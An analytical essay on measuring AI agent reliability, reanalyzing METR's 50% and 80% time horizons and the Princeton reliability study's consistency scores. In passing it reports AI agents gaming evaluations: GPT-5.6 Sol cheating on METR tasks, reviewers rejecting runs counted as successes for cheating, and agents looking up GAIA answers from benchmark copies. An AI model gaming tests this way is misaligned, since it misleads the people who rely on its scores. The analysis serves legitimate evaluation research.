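The uncorrected horizons in the table below are calculated from METR's SIMEX table, which lists the noise-corrected horizons and the percentage by which the correction changed each one. The calculated values are approximate because METR rounded the percentages.

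| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% and 80% horizons | Ratio | Same, corrected for noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 h; 1 h 10 min | 10 | 7 h 38 min; 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Logistic, at least one failure in 200 | 11.2 h; 1 h 17 min | 9 | 7 h 4 min; 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 h; 1 h 8 min | 10 | 6 h 49 min; 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |
| Logistic, slope shared by all models | 8.4 h; 1 h 36 min | 5.2 | 7 h 51 min; 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |

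The noise correction hardly changes the shared-slope ratio and moves the other three ratios towards it. If the correction is roughly right, about half of the original factor of ten came from the method.

The standard and shared-slope curves are similar even though their ratios are so different. With the values above, the standard curve predicts that Opus 4.6 passes 81% of runs on one-hour tasks, and the shared-slope curve predicts 86%. For eight-hour tasks, the predictions are 56% and 51%. Gaps of five points are hard to detect with so few tasks of each length. But because both curves fall slowly, a small difference in predicted success rate makes a large difference to the horizon, which is the task length at which a curve reaches a given success rate.

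METR tested which curve predicts better by leaving out one model's runs on one family of tasks, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the missing results. It repeated this for every model and task family. The shared slope had a smaller error than the standard fit and all the other alternatives on both of METR's measures. Fithian and Nguyen reanalyzed METR's data and found that the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

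The shared slope may be a better guess than a model's own slope only because there is too little data to estimate each one well, so this result doesn't prove that all models have the same slope. Either way, it's a good reason to doubt the ratio of ten for Opus 4.6. But a shared slope gives every model the same horizon ratio by construction, so it can't be used to tell whether 80% horizons have grown more slowly than 50% horizons.

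Fithian and Nguyen improved the predictions further by letting the curve bend, again with one shape for all models. The bend reflects how little harder tasks get for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. It mattered most for models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models were outside METR's original confidence intervals. The strongest models' curves barely changed.

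Even the remaining factor of about five mostly reflects differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, as GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks suggested. Fithian and Nguyen found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. That share would be about 60% if each run were independent and succeeded at the rate the curve predicts.

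### Typical tasks and random tasks

Moss (2026) argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The corrections above suggest the opposite.

Moss's model gives each task its own difficulty, so "80% success" can refer either to a typical task, meaning one of average difficulty for its length, or to a task picked at random from all those of that length. The 80% horizon is shorter for random tasks because, if an agent passes a typical task 80% of the time, its success rate can be at most 20 points higher on an easier task but up to 80 points lower on a harder one. For Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizon was around 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's was 42 minutes.

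Moss at first believed that METR's method gave the typical horizon. In the comments under his post, a METR researcher replied that the curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, because METR fits it to all runs on all tasks of a given length. Moss accepted that METR doesn't calculate the typical horizon, but he doubted that its curve gives the random-task horizon either. A statistician who works with METR then described a statistical model that used the random-task definition and gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

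The statistician suggested that Moss's estimates are so low because he treats errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty. If an expert guesses 20 minutes for a two-hour task, Moss's model counts it as an exceptionally hard 20-minute task. Such errors could be common among the longest tasks, since only about five of the 30 longest have times from people who completed them.

Random tasks are the right standard for a company that can't tell in advance which jobs will be hard for an agent. But Moss's numbers for random tasks are hard to believe. He gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes, whereas METR found that the models of that time almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes. His argument is still a useful warning that 80% horizons are imprecise. For one model and one set of tasks, competent statisticians have produced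 estimates ranging from 5 minutes to well over an hour.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. For 99%, the odds are 99 to one, so the horizon is h · (1/99)^(1/β). The following results apply the formula to Opus 4.6 with each of the two slopes. They illustrate the formula and are not measurements of the model.

| Success rate | Standard fit | Shared slope |
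|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 36 min |
| 90% | 18 min | 36 min |
| 95% | 5 min | 15 min |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 2 min |

The shared-slope and standard fits give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of 1.4, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than six. A manager who trusted the shared-slope fit might hand over two-minute jobs without checks, while one who trusted the standard fit would hand over almost nothing unchecked. Neither fit is reliable at 99%, because the logistic curve fits very short tasks worst.

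To measure a 99% horizon properly, researchers would need to observe enough failures near that length. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass 20 different tasks in a row 82% of the time, and an agent at 97% would do so 54% of the time, so a clean record on 20 tasks can't distinguish the two agents. METR estimates that it would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains. The tasks must be varied because an agent may have a weakness that only one kind of task exposes.

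The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken or had faulty scoring, even a perfect agent would pass only 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. The same faults would hardly affect the 50% horizon. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to collect reliable human times.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown similarly so far. This forecast is about growth, so it could be correct even if nobody knows whether the current 99% horizon is closer to 19 seconds or two minutes.

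## Have 80% horizons grown more slowly than 50% horizons?

METR's forecast for 99% horizons depends on its claim that 50% and 80% horizons have so far grown at similar rates. If the 80% horizon has grown more slowly, the horizon ratio should have risen from one generation of models to the next.

### The published horizons

METR changed its task suite and later corrected its curve fitting, so its figures fall into three sets that don't form a single series. In the table, the old-suite horizons for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's figures as quoted by tdko. The corrected new-suite values come from the data file behind METR's time-horizon page, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

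| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old suite** | | | |
| o3, April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | about 15 min | 7.1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | just under 3 h | 32 min | just over 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
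| **New suite, before the correction** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 h | 42 min | about 7 |
| **New suite, after the correction** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 6.3 |
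| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

The middle set has only one row, which combines two sources. The five-hour figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The 42-minute figure is the METR estimate that Moss compared with his own. It matches neither the old suite nor the corrected fit, so it probably comes from the new suite before the correction.

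METR added no models to this series between May and early October 2026. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust and gave no 80% horizon. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Horizons from METR's wider suite would be separate from the three sets of horizons above.

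### Claude Opus 4.5 and the stalled 80% horizon

The evidence that 80% horizons were growing more slowly than 50% horizons was strongest in late 2025. Between the releases of o3 in April and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the record 50% horizon more than tripled, from 1 hour 32 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes. But Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for o3 and 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which also came out in November.

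METR attributed Opus 4.5's flatter success curve to gains mainly on longer tasks. Some LessWrong users suspected instead that the 50% horizon was too high. One of them assumed that Anthropic's Opus models were improving at the same rate as its smaller Sonnet models, and worked out when Opus should have reached each of its scores. Opus 4.5 reached its 80% horizon about a month later than this predicted, and its 50% horizon four and a half months earlier. Its scores on two other measures of capability were roughly on time or about a month early, so only the 50% horizon was far from the prediction. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon, 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, included much lower values.

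Another LessWrong user also found some statistical evidence for a lag. They fitted a trend to the slopes of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards and found that the curves had become flatter over time (p ≈ 0.04), which means higher ratios. But release date explained only about 30% of the variation between models, and the ratio moved between about 4 and 7 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with no obvious direction. Across all companies, the trend was statistically significant only once Opus 4.5 was included.

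But Opus 4.5's ratio later fell from 10.7 to 6.0, even though the model hadn't changed. Its 80% horizon rose to 42 minutes on the new suite, which has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. A correction to the fit then raised it to 49 minutes, while the 50% horizon ended up almost where it started. The most striking example of stalled reliability therefore came largely from the choice of tasks and the fitting method.

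Claude Opus 4.6 is now the outlier, with a 50% horizon ten times its 80% horizon, though about half of that ratio may come from the method. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in the same month, has about half the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon, so the records at the two success rates belonged to different models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, as Metavert summarises it, gives the public frontier as about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. The first figure matches Opus 4.6 and the second matches Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ratio of eight between them doesn't describe either model.

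Cheating can also make reliability seem to lag. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. Any cheating they missed would flatten the curve and raise the horizon ratio, and the effect would grow as newer models cheated more.

### Growth rates at 50% and 80%

METR's original 2025 study found similar trends at both success rates, with 80% horizons about five times shorter. The FAQ on METR's time-horizon page still calls the two trends "very similar". Two critics of METR's work accept this. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too unrealistic to tell us much, but grants that models improve at a similar rate at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, writes that the 80% graph has the same general shape at a much lower level. He objects that a model can succeed half the time and still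 be unreliable, which is true but concerns the level of the 80% horizon rather than its growth.

The corrected figures from the new suite can support either side, depending on where the comparison ends:

| Compared with Claude Opus 4.5 | Growth of 50% horizon | Growth of 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3.6 times | 3.8 times |

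In February 2026, someone who followed only Anthropic's models would have seen a clear lag. Two months later, Mythos Preview had removed it.

Mythos Preview is weaker evidence against a lag than its ratio of 5.6 suggests. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so it gives the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours". If the true figure were 30 hours, the ratio would be almost ten. The 80% horizon of about three hours is well within the suite's range, so METR can keep measuring progress at 80% after the 50% horizon becomes too long to measure reliably, but it can't calculate a reliable ratio without both.

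Doubling times are estimated from many models, so they depend less on any single one. Metavert gives METR's current estimate for the 50% horizon since 2023 as 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. An indirect calculation gives almost the same doubling time for the 80% horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That would be 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

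Errors in human completion times affect the horizons' growth rates less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks where METR estimated the time. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

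METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Those people would have finished the hard tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they really are. This would hold down 50% horizons more than 80% horizons, because the 50% horizons of recent models lie among the longer tasks. The 50% horizon could then be growing faster than METR estimates, and the real ratio of 50% to 80% horizons could be rising.

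The easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also hide slower improvement at 80% reliability. This would be the case if the two horizons grew equally fast while only the 80% horizon was still in that stretch.

The data are also too noisy to rule out a moderate lag. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every four months and the 80% horizon every five. After a year, the first has grown eightfold and the second 5.3-fold, so a ratio of 5 between them has become 7.6. A change of that size would be hard to detect among the models METR measured between November 2025 and April 2026, whose ratios ranged from 4.3 to 10.3. METR's figures do make it unlikely that 80% horizons have not been growing, as seemed to be the case in late 2025.

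### How many months a constant ratio amounts to

If both horizons grow at the same rate, the 80% horizon follows the 50% horizon with a fixed delay. A ratio of 5 means that the 80% horizon has to double 2.3 times to reach the current 50% horizon, since 2^2.3 is about 5. In general,

delay = log₂(horizon ratio) × doubling time

A ratio of 5 means a delay of 16 months if the doubling time is seven months, METR's original estimate, but only nine months if it is four months. The wait for reliable performance has therefore become shorter even if the ratio hasn't changed, and it would lengthen again if progress slowed. A ratio of 10, like that of Opus 4.6, adds one more doubling, which makes the delay about 13 months at the faster rate.

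Comparisons between individual models roughly match the predicted nine-month delay between a 50% horizon and an 80% horizon of the same length. On the new suite, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about three and a half hours before the correction, and probably a little less after it. Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. o3 had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half in April 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an 80% horizon of that length ten months later, though this second comparison mixes the old and new suites.

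This gives a rough planning rule for a company whose work resembles METR's tasks. If the best agents now complete half of its three-hour jobs, the best agents a little under a year from now should complete 80% of them, as long as the trend continues. Reaching 95% or 99% would take much longer, and nobody has measured the ratios well enough to calculate how long.

### Comparing agents with people

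People don't complete 80% of long tasks either, so one LessWrong user proposed replacing the fixed success rate with the human success rate. This human-relative horizon is the task length up to which an agent is more likely to succeed than the people METR tested.

To calculate an agent's human-relative horizon, we fit the same kind of curve to the human attempts and find where it crosses the agent's curve. On the old suite, people had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56, while GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.84. At task length t in minutes, the odds of success are (98/t)^0.56 for people and (137/t)^0.84 for GPT-5. GPT-5 has better odds on short tasks, but its odds fall faster as tasks get longer. The odds are equal at about 269 minutes, or four and a half hours, which is GPT-5's human-relative horizon.

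The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with seven months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The user also argued that growth was faster than exponential, because the crossing point moves to infinity once the agent's curve becomes as flat as the human one. An extrapolation put this around the middle of 2026.

But beating METR's human testers doesn't make an agent reliable. On four-and-a-half-hour tasks, GPT-5 and the humans both succeeded only about 36% of the time. The human curve also implies that skilled professionals have an 80% horizon of just eight minutes. It's hard to believe that people with about five years' experience fail a fifth of ten-minute jobs in their own field, and METR itself considers these human success rates too low.

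Opus 4.5's curve on the old task suite was almost exactly as flat as the human one. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, up from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The proposal's author warned against taking this literally, and recalculated the horizons assuming that people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Opus 4.5's horizon then fell to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's under the same assumption.

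Opus 4.5's flat curve looked like superhuman progress here, but the same curve made reliability seem to stall at 80%. If we use the model's corrected horizons from the new suite and leave the human curve unchanged, the crossing point moves from 800,000 years to about 90 hours. We can't use a measure this sensitive to judge whether agents are catching up with people in reliability. Better human data would help, especially from people with a strong reason to finish the long tasks.

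### Horizons on real research work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that agents can complete with 80% success in the companies' own research work. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He also used the Epoch index to extend METR's 80% trend to current models, which gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

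Part of this gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this would still leave the real horizons three or four times shorter than the benchmark suggests. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

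He compares real work with a benchmark at the same success rate, so his comparison doesn't show whether the 80% horizon lagged behind the 50% horizon. For that, we can use OpenAI's success rates for two ranges of task length. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the rate for tasks of two to four hours doubled after March, from 23% to 46%. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours grew by a larger factor, from 13% to 35%.

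In March, doubling the task length halved the odds of success, for a slope of 1 and a horizon ratio of 4. In the later figures, doubling the length divided the odds by only 1.6, for a slope of about 0.66 and a ratio of about 8. If we draw METR's kind of curve through the middle of each range, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours, while the 80% horizon grew only from 13 to 16 minutes. This would be a severe lag, and it fits Naam's observation of slow growth at 80%.

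But the calculation uses only two ranges of task length, and it estimates the 80% horizons by extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15 minutes. If the latest success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the ratio would have been about 5. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

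## What did the Princeton study find about reliability over 24 months of models?

Time horizons pool many different tasks, so they can't show whether agents have become more consistent from one run to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University examined this directly by running the same tasks repeatedly with 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy, their term for average success, had brought only small improvements in reliability. But their reliability score covers much more than whether repeated runs succeed, and on one of its components, an agent that always fails scores the same as one that always succeeds.

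### The experiment

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from small, cheap ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested each on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation split of GAIA, whose questions people find simple but which take several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation. A GAIA run passes only if its short final answer matches the reference answer. The second was τ-bench's airline tasks, of which the researchers used 26 after dropping 24 that had errors.

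The researchers planned to run every task five times. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, which was not possible for reasoning models (those that write out their thinking before they answer). A temperature of zero removes most of the deliberate randomness, leaving variation from causes such as rounding errors and server load. The researchers warn that this setting may make agents look more reliable than they would be in practice, since an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

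They then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance. In the first, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. In the second, they changed the format of data and tools, for example by turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". In the third, they made some tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

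### What goes into the reliability score

The overall score is a plain average of three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1: consistency, predictability and robustness.

Consistency is an average of three scores. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, success or failure. Trajectory consistency compares the agent's actions across runs, giving equal weight to how often it used each type of action and the order in which it used them. Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary. GPT-5.5's resource consistency was 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average cost, and 0.84 on the airline tasks, which corresponds to about a sixth of the average cost.

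Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1 and averaged over the three disturbances. Predictability is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score, the same as variation in cost. An agent that reached the right answer by a different route every time would lose points for trajectory consistency, even though most customers wouldn't care. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied routes can be useful in open-ended work, and suggest that users leave this measure out when it doesn't matter to them.

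The Princeton study leaves safety out of its overall score, arguing that averaging it with the other measures would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have an excellent average. The separate safety score is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity.

That's a good reason, but leaving safety out of the overall score also makes progress look smaller. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5.5 did in 6%. The overall score rose by 0.18 between these two models, and would have risen by 0.24 if safety had been a fourth equal part.

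### Results by release date

The team publishes its results on a dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table combines the dashboard's figures for three models, including those from the *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the *Agent* page for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.2 figures are for the model without extended reasoning.

| Model and release date | GAIA: average success | GAIA: outcome consistency | GAIA: overall reliability | Airline: average success | Airline: outcome consistency | Airline: overall reliability |
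|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.89 |

Across all 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in overall reliability on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. They suggest that the airline's fixed set of tools helps agents behave consistently, while the open web gives them more ways to go wrong. They also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, the comparison is presumably with GPT-5.2 at its medium reasoning setting, because the GPT-5.2 version in the table scored lower than GPT-5.5.

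Reliability rose less than accuracy partly because it started higher. Claude 3 Haiku already had an overall reliability of 0.70 on the airline tasks, so later models could improve by at most 0.30. GPT-5.5 closed 63% of that gap, compared with 74% of the gap between Haiku's accuracy and 100%, so reliability is only slightly behind by this measure. The difference is larger on GAIA, where the figures are 32% for reliability and 57% for accuracy.

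The gain on the airline tasks is also weak evidence about repeated success, because about five sixths of it came from predictability, which depends heavily on accuracy. If an agent always claims to be 90% confident and its accuracy rises from 20.5% to 79.5%, its predictability rises from 0.35 to 0.83, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Haiku and GPT-5.5 actually scored 0.38 and 0.84. Recent models did become better calibrated, but higher accuracy alone could have produced most of the increase in predictability.

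### Consistency and robustness in detail

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA, which means that two runs of the same question had different outcomes about a quarter of the time.

The Princeton researchers also found that agents choose similar actions from run to run but perform them in a different order, which they take as a sign of unstable planning. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for its mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. But the way the scores are defined means the order score can never be higher than the mix score. The mix score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of frequencies are. The order score uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. Two runs with a different mix of actions must also differ as sequences,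 and the edit distance, as a share of the longer run, is always at least as large as the divergence. Only the size of the gap is informative, and on the airline tasks GPT-5.5's gap was small, with 0.88 for mix and 0.82 for order.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes them vary more between runs. This may be true of actions and costs, but a simpler explanation for outcomes is that weak models fail the same tasks every time. If Claude 3 Haiku had passed each GAIA question at random with a probability of 12.9%, its long-run outcome consistency would still have been 0.55.

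Rabanser and colleagues recognise this effect in their analysis of GAIA's three difficulty levels. Some models were more consistent on harder questions, and the researchers think this is probably because the models consistently got them wrong. For the same reason, a weak model can be more consistent than a strong one on the same questions.

Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to tool failures and changed formats, but the test of tool failures may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software disturbs 20% of calls, then retries each disturbed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls. The researchers say that their disturbances cover only some of what agents meet in real use.

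Rewritten instructions caused more trouble. On GAIA, the ratio of accuracy on rewritten questions to normal accuracy ranged from 0.66, for Claude 3 Haiku, to 1.00. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91, a clear improvement on GPT-5.2's 0.73. But the rewrites weren't always equivalent to the originals. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewrites already includes the name Paris. This makes the task easier, while a rewrite that loses a detail could make it impossible.

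### The faulty airline tasks

The 24 airline tasks that the study left out had errors that another team, Cuadron and colleagues, identified in 2025. Some had answer keys with the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that wasn't eligible for cancellation. Some requests were ambiguous, and some tasks became impossible because they referred to dates in the past.

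On the *Benchmark* pages of earlier versions of the dashboard, which covered 13 agents, average success was 44% on all 50 tasks and 62% on the 26 sound tasks. The best agent's success rate was 59% on the full set and 83% on the sound tasks. These figures imply that agents passed only about a quarter of their runs on the faulty tasks. Removing those tasks also improved predictability and safety for almost every agent. One reason is that a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it solves a task correctly and says so with confidence.

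By the formula then in use, outcome consistency averaged 0.52 both with and without the faulty tasks. A wrong answer key can make an agent fail every run, which counts as perfect outcome consistency. Ambiguous tasks probably lower consistency, because the agent can interpret them differently each time.

The team found a similar problem in its own GAIA scaffold, which failed on every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. That bug would have lowered accuracy and raised outcome consistency. The scaffold also had loopholes that exposed GAIA's answers to agents, including an input file that contained the correct answer and unrestricted access to websites that host copies of the benchmark. In many cases, agents had gone straight to such a copy to look up the answer. The final version of the study fixes these faults.

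### A correction to the formula

The final version also corrects a mistake in the outcome consistency formula that four readers noticed. The first version divided the variation between runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate, but it estimated the two quantities in incompatible ways. The score was below zero whenever the runs disagreed, and the software then raised it to zero. An agent that passed four runs out of five therefore got the same score for that task as one that passed three. Under the corrected formula, the first agent scores 0.36 and the second 0.04.

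The old dashboard page *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows how misleading the original scores could be. One agent has 32% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.69, while another has 72% accuracy and an outcome consistency of only 0.58. These consistency scores are the shares of tasks on which all runs ended alike, 18 of 26 and 15 of 26. The accuracy figures fit three runs per task for the first agent and five for the second. Having fewer runs made the test easier for the weaker agent, since a fair coin lands the same way three times in a row 25% of the time, but five times in a row only about 6%.

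The correction didn't change the team's conclusion. *New Paper*, the AI as Normal Technology newsletter post that introduced the first version, described the reliability gains of 14 models as "modest", and the final version calls them small.

### Does flat outcome consistency mean that reliability lags?

For a task with success rate p, the corrected formula is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half its runs. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% and then to 90% on every task therefore goes from 0.64 to 0 and back to 0.64. Someone who saw only the first two scores would conclude that its reliability had collapsed, and someone who saw only the first and last would conclude that two years of work had achieved nothing.

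Using only a few runs can also inflate the score. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between passes and failures, and by chance the split is often more lopsided than three to two. Such an agent scores 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three.

The GAIA results follow the pattern the formula predicts. The two agents with the lowest accuracy, 12.9% and 25.7%, have outcome consistencies of 0.84 and 0.82. Two agents with accuracies of 33% and 34% both score 0.58. The four agents above 68% score 0.83 or 0.84, about the same as the weakest agent. A line through all these points would be nearly flat, but the weakest agents are consistent because they repeatedly fail most tasks, while the strongest repeatedly solve most of them.

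Outcome consistency does have an exact relationship to pass^k. On a single task, the difference between the success rate and the chance of passing twice is p − p², or p(1 − p). Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaging over tasks gives

average success − pass^2 = (1 − outcome consistency) / 4

If outcome consistency stays flat while average success rises, pass^2 must rise by as many percentage points as the average. A flat consistency line on the dashboard means that the gap between average success and pass^2 hasn't changed, but the chance of repeated success can still be rising.

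On GAIA, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same outcome consistency. With a small adjustment for having only five runs, the formula gives a pass^2 of about 20% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for GPT-5.5. That's a gain of 30 points, the same as the gain in average success.

The airline results allow a more detailed check. GPT-5.5's average of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, which means three runs of each task. With five runs of each task, or 130 in all, no number of successes gives 79.5%. The scores on *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* all fit three runs exactly. A task with one or two successes in three then scores 1/9, so the published averages reveal how many tasks had mixed results:

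| Model | Average success | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

Outcome consistency barely moved, because the number of tasks with mixed results fell from seven to five. But the number of tasks that the agent passed every time rose from at most three to at least 18. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, average success rose by 19 points and pass^3 rose by 19 to 27 points. An airline that wanted to hand over these tasks would not have seen reliability lag behind average success.

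There are too few tasks for this to prove that consistency is catching up. If one more or one fewer task had mixed results, outcome consistency would change by 0.034, which is the whole difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Pass^k also tends to rise faster than average success once average success is high, so we would expect some of this increase from the arithmetic alone.

### What remains of the lag

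On GAIA, the outcome formula isn't the main reason overall reliability lags. If GPT-5.5 had kept Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency of 0.84, its overall score would have been 0.82 instead of 0.79. GPT-5.5's costs varied as much as Haiku's, and its actions were slightly less repeatable. Both matter to a company that has to budget for an agent or audit what it does, but they have little bearing on whether a customer gets the right result twice.

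GPT-5.5 was also less consistent on GAIA than other agents with similar accuracy. Its outcome consistency was 0.60 at 63% accuracy, compared with 0.76 for an agent with 55% accuracy and 0.84 for one with 69%. Its low consistency was therefore not a weakness of capable models in general.

The scaffold may have contributed. The study used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues say others could give quite different results. They plan to test Claude Code and Codex next. They also accessed OpenAI's models through the company's Chat Completions interface instead of its newer Responses interface. This may have lowered those models' scores, and GPT-5.2's 33% on GAIA is surprisingly low for a leading model of December 2025.

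### Would more capable agents be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately, despite the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time or on different ones.

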